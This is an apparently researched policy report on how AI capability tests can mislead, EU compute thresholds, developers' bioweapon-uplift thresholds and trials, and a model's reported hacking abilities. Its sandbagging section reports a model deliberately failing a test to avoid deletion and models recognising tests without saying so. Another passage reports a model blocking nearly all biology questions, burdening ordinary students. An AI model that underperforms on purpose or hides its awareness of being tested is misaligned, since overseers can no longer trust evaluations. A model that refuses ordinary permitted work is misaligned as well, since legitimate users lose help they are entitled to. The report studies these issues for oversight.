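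The classification had not changed by August 2026. Comments on the opinion were due by 2 February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Consultations* page, and Rethwilm and colleagues still described it as preliminary six months later. At a working group meeting in March, the Commission said it did not plan to change the list of non-medical products covered by the regulation until the EU had adopted a wider reform of its device laws, according to the consultancy Casus (2026). The Commission proposed that reform in December 2025, and the European Parliament's public health committee has since put forward its own amendments, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

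Rethwilm and colleagues would replace the single high-risk class with separate requirements for consumers, commercial operators such as wellness centres, and researchers. Consumers would get the strictest protection because they have the least training and no ethics committee overseeing them. EU rules already distinguish between professional and lay users of other non-medical equipment, such as devices that use intense pulses of light on the skin. The proposal would still not cover do-it-yourself stimulators, so stricter requirements for finished headsets could push some users towards these devices, which worry the scientific committee most.

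## AI benchmark gains: real abilities or products of the measurement

In the depression trials, researchers argued over a difference of two or three points. Scores on AI tests have risen much more. On one set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent to 97.6 percent in fourteen months. Sampling error does not explain a gain that large, but officials still need to know whether it reflects what AI models can do or how people tested them.

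### How a model gets its score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually with known answers. Testers give each task to the model through a program called a harness, which runs any tools the rules allow and collects the answer. Another program marks the answers, and the score is the share of correct answers. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and testers limit how many a model may use.

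Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes how the research organisation tests models on very hard mathematics. The model can run code and use up to a million tokens, and must submit a short program that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, even if the model made only one slip at the end of a long calculation. Testers can therefore change a model's score without changing the model, by altering the token limit, the tools, the number of attempts or the marking rule.

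### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried people who study AI risk, because a developer might test a model, find no dangerous ability, and then train a larger one that has it.

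*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, its chance of getting the whole task right is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Whole tasks correct | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 20% | 1.5 |
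| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily, while success on the whole task rises more than fivefold. Weaker models can appear to lack the ability entirely. A model with a step accuracy of 0.5 completes about one task in a thousand, so it would score zero on a 100-task test about 91 percent of the time.

Schaeffer and his colleagues connected this to model size with a formula for the chance of getting one token right, p = exp(−(N/c)^α). N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and c and α are constants, with α negative. As N grows, (N/c)^α shrinks towards zero and p rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has L tokens and all must be right, accuracy is about p^L, which climbs steeply when L is large. The average number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls much more gradually. The formula assumes errors are independent, which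 the researchers admit is untrue, but it reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

The researchers then tested the idea on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With all-or-nothing marking, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. When they marked the same answers by how many tokens needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. The largest model also had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the test included no models in between that could show a gradual rise.

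The same pattern appeared in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two marking rules, both of which give full marks or none. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced one of these rules with the Brier score, which takes account of the probability a model gives the right answer, and the jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA models disappeared.

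Other researchers found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on two multiple-choice exams by the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer. Both measures still improved sharply once the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that had learned addition from different random starting points. Even on a continuous measure, the models fell into separate clusters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence.

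### What the scoring argument means for risk

The scoring argument is about whether people can predict an ability, and it does not make the ability less real. If an attack works only when all ten steps succeed, the all-or-nothing score is the right measure of the danger, and its rise from 11 to 60 percent matters. An official who saw only the step scores rise from 80 to 95 percent might think the improvement was modest.

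The argument is most useful for early warning. Developers' safety policies often assume that weaker "precursor" abilities will appear before dangerous ones, giving them time to prepare. If step accuracy rises smoothly, testers can track it and estimate when success on the whole task will become likely. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) objects that nobody can guarantee this order. A new training method, for example, might produce the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time.

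Average step accuracy can also mislead. Suppose a model gets nine steps of a ten-step task right 99 percent of the time and the tenth only 12 percent of the time. Its average step accuracy is about 90 percent. If every step had that accuracy, the model would complete 36 percent of tasks, but it completes 11 percent. If the next model gets the tenth step right 99 percent of the time too, the completion rate jumps to 90 percent. No change of metric would remove this jump, and a person who could do the tenth step would already get most of the benefit from the first model.

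Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. A model that succeeds 11 percent of the time has a 69 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. This helps a user who can recognise a success and loses little by failing, but it helps much less when each failure uses up materials or alerts the target.

### The 2025 dispute over reasoning models

In June 2025, Apple researchers tested "reasoning" models, which write out long workings before they answer (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, *The Illusion of Thinking*). They suspected that models had seen questions from standard mathematics exams during training, so they instead used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time and check move by move with a program. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.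 Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks.

Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, but both kinds scored close to zero on the hardest. As the puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning models also wrote out less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to reason.

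Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test itself had caused many of the failures. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The Apple team included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and marked the models wrong for not solving them. Solutions to the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles were longer than the models could write. At about ten tokens a move, 13 disks take around 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked models for a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, most answers were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for precise figures.

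The Apple team accepted part of this and, in a revised version, removed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models had started to fail at seven or eight disks, and a full solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. They had also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Lawsen acknowledged that the failures came well before the token limit and suggested that models were choosing to stop early. That explanation does not fit the Apple data on eight disks, where the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

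All-or-nothing marking may explain some of what remains. A model that gets 98 percent of its moves right would make its first mistake around move 50 on average and would complete all 255 moves less than 1 percent of the time. On a graph this looks like a collapse, even though the model gets almost every move right. All-or-nothing marking cannot be the whole explanation, because one model made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10.

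The two sides also measured different abilities. The Apple puzzles tested whether a model can carry out a long procedure exactly without tools, and Lawsen's request tested whether it knows the procedure and can write it as code. The Apple researchers said that allowing tools would reveal nothing about reasoning. Excluding tools was fair for their question, but a regulator usually cares what people can do with a model, and people use models with tools.

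Later models have overtaken the result. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the model had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. The proof is new, so the model cannot have memorised it from its training data.

### FrontierMath from July 2025 to September 2026

Tier 4 of FrontierMath started in July 2025 with 50 problems, 48 of them private. Each takes a specialist hours or days. The best early score was about 5 or 6 percent. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports a best score of 6.3 percent, or three problems, and zero for most leading models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, along with OpenAI's announcement, show that scores have risen since then.

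| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.3% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The last column matters because Epoch AI changed the test in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems in the whole FrontierMath collection. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed seven. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* gives the original estimate of faulty problems as 7 percent. Faulty problems usually lower scores, since a model that finds the true answer can be marked wrong. Epoch AI had also raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out of tokens, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

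Repairs to the test may therefore explain some of the jump from 38 to 83 percent, but they cannot explain the whole rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to score on, o4-mini would have solved only three of the remaining 29 or so, about 10 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both took the corrected version, so the repairs did not cause the difference between their scores. Astra's score works out to 40 of the 41 private problems.

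Leaked questions are a more serious worry, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 as a check. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55 percent of the withheld ones, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Anthropic, which had no such access, reached 87.8 percent on the corrected version with Claude Fable 5.1.

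Once models score near 100 percent on a test, it can no longer distinguish between them or measure further improvement. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* presents a harder test, made up of 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the test needs no answer key that could leak. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 (3 percent) on a budget of $300 per problem.

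### High scores and unreliable answers

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when a question counted as passed only if the model was right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of the question.

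Part of this drop occurs because the task has ten steps and every answer has to be right, so small error rates add up. The questions also exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Errors in perceiving the pictures accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers.

The results of FrontierMath and Humanity's First Exam are compatible, and which one matters depends on the use. A hospital that wants a model to read forms needs to know how often it fails on simple ones. Someone who wants one new proof or one working attack can run the model many times and keep the best result. A model with dual-use abilities can therefore be too unreliable for many people it would help but good enough for some who would misuse it.

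### How tests overstate and understate ability

When test questions leak into a model's training data, which is known as contamination, the model looks better than it is because it can recall answers instead of working them out. Shojaee and colleagues found a hint of this in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where models did worse on the 2025 paper than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better. Testers can check for contamination by writing new questions. OpenAI did this with a hacking benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent, and the model scored 39 percent on a version built from software flaws of the previous three months. The new questions may also have been harder, so leakage may not account for all of the difference.

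Scores on narrow tasks can mislead even when the test questions haven't leaked. If a model answers 60 percent of the questions in a set correctly, testers can expect about 60 percent on further questions of the same kind. But real work comes with unclear instructions and missing information, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's performance on it could be better or worse than its test score.

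Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which better tools raised the share of one type of software flaw that a model exploited from 5 percent to 71 percent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that good external tools raised average success on a programming benchmark by almost 40 percent in late 2024, though the gap has since narrowed. The institute acknowledges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it may generally underestimate what models can do at their best.

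The harness alone can change a score substantially. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, with OpenAI's own harness, which changed two settings. *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, an article by the software vendor MindStudio, gives its score under the standard interface as 62.7 percent. Technical problems also lower scores. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4, connection errors affected eight of the 48 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch generally marked those problems wrong.

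A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which an OpenAI model found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers to a chemistry test and then deliberately failed it. AISI found that models could sandbag when told to, but as of 2025 it had seen no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. The OpenAI experiment is consistent with this, because the experimenters had planted a reason to fail. Detecting sandbagging is getting harder, though. O'Brien reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

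### Why a test gives only a lower bound

If a model completes a task under fair conditions, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used poor prompts, too few tokens or a faulty answer key. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations establish a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, limits what the lower bound covers, because repeating a memorised answer does not show that a model can solve new problems of the same kind.

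If testers try hard to bring out an ability in a model and fail, the result is still useful evidence. To judge the risk of misuse, they only need to find what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. Testers can draw fairly strong conclusions from failure if they have better tools than likely attackers and versions of the model without safety training. Those conclusions become unreliable if an attacker steals the model and spends more effort on it than the testers did. They also offer little protection against a model that hides its abilities, since it might use skills that no tester managed to bring out.

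A laboratory could confirm a negative result for nanotubes with a second test that worked on a different principle. AI testing has no such independent method yet, so when a test of a model comes back negative, a regulator also has to consider how much effort went into the test.

### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model is classified this way if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Officials can use benchmarks and other technical tools to decide whether a model meets this standard.

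The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after weighing factors such as benchmark results and the number of users.

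The main argument for using computation as a shortcut is that a developer can estimate how much it will need before training starts, when there is no model to test. The estimate also does not depend on prompts, answer keys or whether a model performs at its full ability. More computation has predictably improved models' ability to predict text. A false alarm leads to an assessment and some paperwork for the developer, not a ban, so a rough measure is easier to accept than in a rule that kept products off the market.

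The main argument against the Act's use of computation is that it is only a stand-in for capability, and the link between the two is weakening. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe gains made after a model is trained, by giving it better tools or letting it compute for longer on each question. In one of their examples, a small model using a new technique of this kind matched larger reasoning models. They also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would. Some of the group work at Google DeepMind, which the Act regulates, but they want to add other kinds of oversight rather than remove the rules for models. The Act counts computation that developers use to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning, but not the computation users need to run it afterwards.

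A fixed computation threshold also becomes less useful over time, because better training methods let a model reach a given ability with less computation. A dangerous model may stay below the threshold while many ordinary ones cross it. The EU's definition of nanomaterials has a similar weakness, since it is based on size and includes harmless materials. The Commission can change the AI threshold without a new law. It can also designate smaller models, which partly solves the problem, but only if somebody tests those models well enough to identify the dangerous ones.

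The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

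## AI help with biological weapons: thresholds applied because risk could not be ruled out

AI companies also set their own thresholds, based on what a model can do rather than on the computation used to train it, and several of these concern biological weapons. The worry is uplift, meaning that people could do better at a task with a model than without it. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out dangerous uplift, though they had not shown that the models gave it.

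### How developers' thresholds work

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company commits itself to stronger safeguards. The company sets it in writing before it has a model that reaches it, so that it doesn't have to invent a standard in the weeks before a launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy pairs its thresholds with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. Under ASL-2, the company trains models to refuse dangerous requests and guards against opportunistic theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. ASL-3 protections have to hold up against sophisticated attackers other than states. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons.

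OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies choose their own thresholds, run the tests, interpret the results and apply the safeguards. Some US states now require large developers to publish such frameworks, but the developers still set the thresholds. Flow Neuroscience also ran the trial of its own headset, but the FDA judged the result.

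### The decisions on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections. Its successor, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on the important tests, and Anthropic wrote that it therefore "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Anthropic released the model with those protections in May 2025, although it had not established that the model needed them.

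Separate programs called classifiers scan questions and answers in real time and block those that would help someone through the long process of making a weapon. They are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and uses more than 100 security controls against theft. One of these limits how fast data can leave its systems, since a file as large as a model's weights takes a long time to copy at low speed. The company said it might loosen the protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

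In July 2025 OpenAI took the same step with ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks for users. It was the first product the company had rated High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in this way but had chosen to be cautious, and it gave the same explanation for GPT-5 in August. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, presents the decision on ChatGPT agent as good practice for the industry.

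### How "cannot rule out" reverses the burden of proof

Anthropic's 2025 rule requires stronger protections if a model has reached the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Regulators usually have to show that a product is dangerous before restricting it, but under this rule doubt is enough to require the safeguards, as it was enough for the EU to ban titanium dioxide in food.

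This rule is easy to trigger because a model that fails a test may still have an ability that the testers did not manage to draw out. Developers could once reasonably argue that a model that did much worse than experts on biology questions was unlikely to be much help to a novice. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, points out that models now beat experts on most of these tests, so developers can no longer rely on this argument. A company without other evidence has to treat each new model as dangerous, however small the actual risk.

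Nordmann's complaint about speculative ethics applies here, since the rule requires doubters to refute a harm that nobody has demonstrated. The reply is that protecting a harmless model costs the company money for classifiers and annoys some scientists, while leaving a dangerous one unprotected could cause enormous and permanent damage. Acting early also helps the company because classifiers take months to build and it can improve them before they are essential. METR's account recommends acting early for the same reason.

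That argument is weaker when the safeguards place a greater burden on users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, as it later acknowledged, so that people in other fields could use the model. The burden fell on students and researchers with ordinary biology questions. "Cannot rule out" also needs a limit, since nobody can rule out a risk completely, and the phrase "sufficiently far below" leaves the company to set that limit.

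### From knowledge tests to laboratory trials

Evidence about biological uplift ranges from cheap tests of a model's knowledge to expensive trials with people. The trials measure uplift more directly but take much longer.

To test models' knowledge, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. AISI reports that models overtook the biologists in early 2024 and were up to 60 percent ahead of the experts by late 2025.

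A harder comparison tests models on the problems experts face when an experiment goes wrong. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on such questions in their own specialities. On AISI's version, the best models scored almost 90 percent higher than the experts. But these tests don't measure whether a novice could use the models' help, which requires knowing what to ask, noticing wrong answers and carrying out the advice.

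Written planning studies test people using AI, but not their laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models and the internet with novices who had only the internet, using eight sets of problems. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce.

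AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable experimental plan, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 20 percent succeeded without AI, for example, about 54 percent would have succeeded with it. Even an increase that large would matter much less if hardly anyone could carry out the plan.

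### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Only a laboratory trial can answer that, and until 2025 the published ones were rare and either very short or limited to about ten people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and were randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no teaching. The tasks represented parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

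The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. These included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just placed under ASL-3, so the trial is the closest thing to a direct check on that decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of two funders. Both advised on the design but had no authority over it.

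The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Hardly anyone did.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25, not significant |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28, significant |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all tasks pooled | | | 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

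The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference was significant when the researchers counted everybody. The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The significant result for regular attenders is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, so the groups may no longer be alike. It is also one of several comparisons, any of which could have come out significant by chance.

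Hong and colleagues made the pooled estimate after seeing how few people had finished. It puts the probability that AI helps with a typical task at about 86 percent. They also split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a good start is counted several times.

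### What the null result can and cannot exclude

The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but it had too few successes to rule out that AI helped. Its researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

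The confidence interval runs from a 76 percent reduction in the completion rate to an increase of 2.6 times. In a separate forecasting exercise, specialists and people with good forecasting records had predicted completion rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, a ratio of 2.25. That ratio is inside the interval, so the trial does not rule out the relative benefit they expected.

The trial does rule out the 27 percent success rate they expected. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 percent, less than half that. Mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to do this work within eight weeks. The trial also makes a fivefold increase very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* used that figure in its questions, and forecasters associated it with a doubling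 in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. Their estimates of the risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's predictions.

These results apply only to the people and conditions in the trial. Some conditions made the work easier than a real attempt would be, because the laboratory was already equipped and participants did the tasks separately without having to combine them. Others made it harder. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and a determined person might use the tools better or work for longer than eight weeks. The trial therefore does not seem to settle whether Anthropic was right to protect Opus 4. The company had said that it could not rule out serious uplift, and a careful trial with 153 people could not fully rule it out either.

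AISI reports a more worrying result from its own unpublished studies. Novices with a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI's summary gives no success rates and no comparison with people who lacked a model, so the result is hard to weigh against the trial. Persistent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often, even if the answers don't help them. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between heavier use and success in growing cells.

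### Bad advice as an explanation for the failures

Commentators disagreed about why the AI group had done so poorly. Some thought its members lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in a laboratory and that text conveys badly. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. Others thought the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice.

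Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested the second explanation using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked at a stage of one core task in which participants had to choose the right components, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that many had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right components and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

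This changes the estimate of how hard the practical work was. The 12 successes are 21 percent of 56 people, but 41 percent of the 29 who made the right choice. If all 60 had made the right choice and 41 percent had succeeded, about 25 would have completed this task. That is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, and this was only one of three tasks. Still, much of the failure came from a problem that better models could solve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They infer that new trials could find more uplift, which is reasonable, although they tested models rather than people.

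Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The trial supports them in part, because more than half of the internet group grew cells without a teacher, a task that was supposed to depend on skills learned from one. The very low completion rates for the whole set of tasks are evidence against their argument.

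A new trial with current models would settle more of this than further analysis of the old one, but trials are slow. According to METR's account, by one of the trial's senior authors, the old trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The author recommends a trial about every six months to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do. Between trials, a company could tighten safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but not on one that people have already downloaded. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still describing trials with more advanced models as future work.

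### Known and novel weapons in autumn 2026

Anthropic now distinguishes two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic's language about CB-1 has become firmer. In 2025 it said that it could not rule out the need for protection. In July 2026 it said that it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and in September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 the same way. That month it went further with Claude Mythos 5.1, judging that the model did have those capabilities. The evidence is mostly about what models know and what people can plan with them, because no published laboratory trial has demonstrated CB-1 capabilities.

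CB-2 is now the disputed threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged Mythos 5.1 to be also below CB-2, with "some uncertainty". In 2025, by contrast, uncertainty about the lower threshold had been enough for the company to apply the stronger protections.

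Anthropic had also changed the definition. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, the threshold used to concern help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The new version requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet, and it might have been difficult to place a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers below the old threshold. A threshold loses some of its value as an advance commitment if the company can redefine it as its models approach it.

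To test Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic asked teams of specialists to use it on stand-in problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's published tests, quotes the main results. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important. The company concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below the CB-2 threshold.

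The estimates of time saved come from graders and participants, who could not observe what would have happened without the model. Teams working without the model would have given a firmer comparison. Mowshowitz agrees with the company's conclusion but asks what score would have changed it, because without an answer outsiders can't check whether the company is applying its threshold consistently. He also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden improvement. His doubt is well founded if poor judgement is the main thing holding the models back, because a single improvement in judgement could then make their other skills useful at once.

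Anthropic limits who can use the full model. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Scientists at approved organisations can therefore ask questions that Fable blocks.

AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, although doing so has become harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Such safeguards also do little for downloadable models, because users can easily remove them.

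Records of actual use are another source of evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026) noted in *Anthropic report* that the company had blocked them although no law required it to. The people in these cases already had scientific training, whereas the 2025 trial recruited novices. According to METR's account, trials with expert teams will be much harder to run because such teams are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new.

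## Claude Mythos Preview: disputed hacking ability and the official response

Anthropic restricted its biology features because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, but when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public on 7 April 2026, it said that its staff had already seen the model do what they feared. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. Security researchers soon disputed how much of this was new, and governments acted before the dispute was settled.

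The argument was about two abilities that people often confused, finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. A vulnerability is a software flaw that somebody could misuse, and an exploit is a program that misuses it, for example to take control of a computer. An attacker needs both, but a defender who wants to repair, or patch, the software mainly needs to know about the vulnerability.

### Anthropic's evidence

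Carlini and colleagues, all at Anthropic, compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, they graded crashes on a five-level scale of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

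The researchers also looked for zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. This avoids contamination, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has published. The oldest flaw they found was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

Outsiders could check little of this because software makers had patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. The researchers admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic fingerprints of the unpublished findings so that anyone can later confirm that the documents existed in April and have not changed since.

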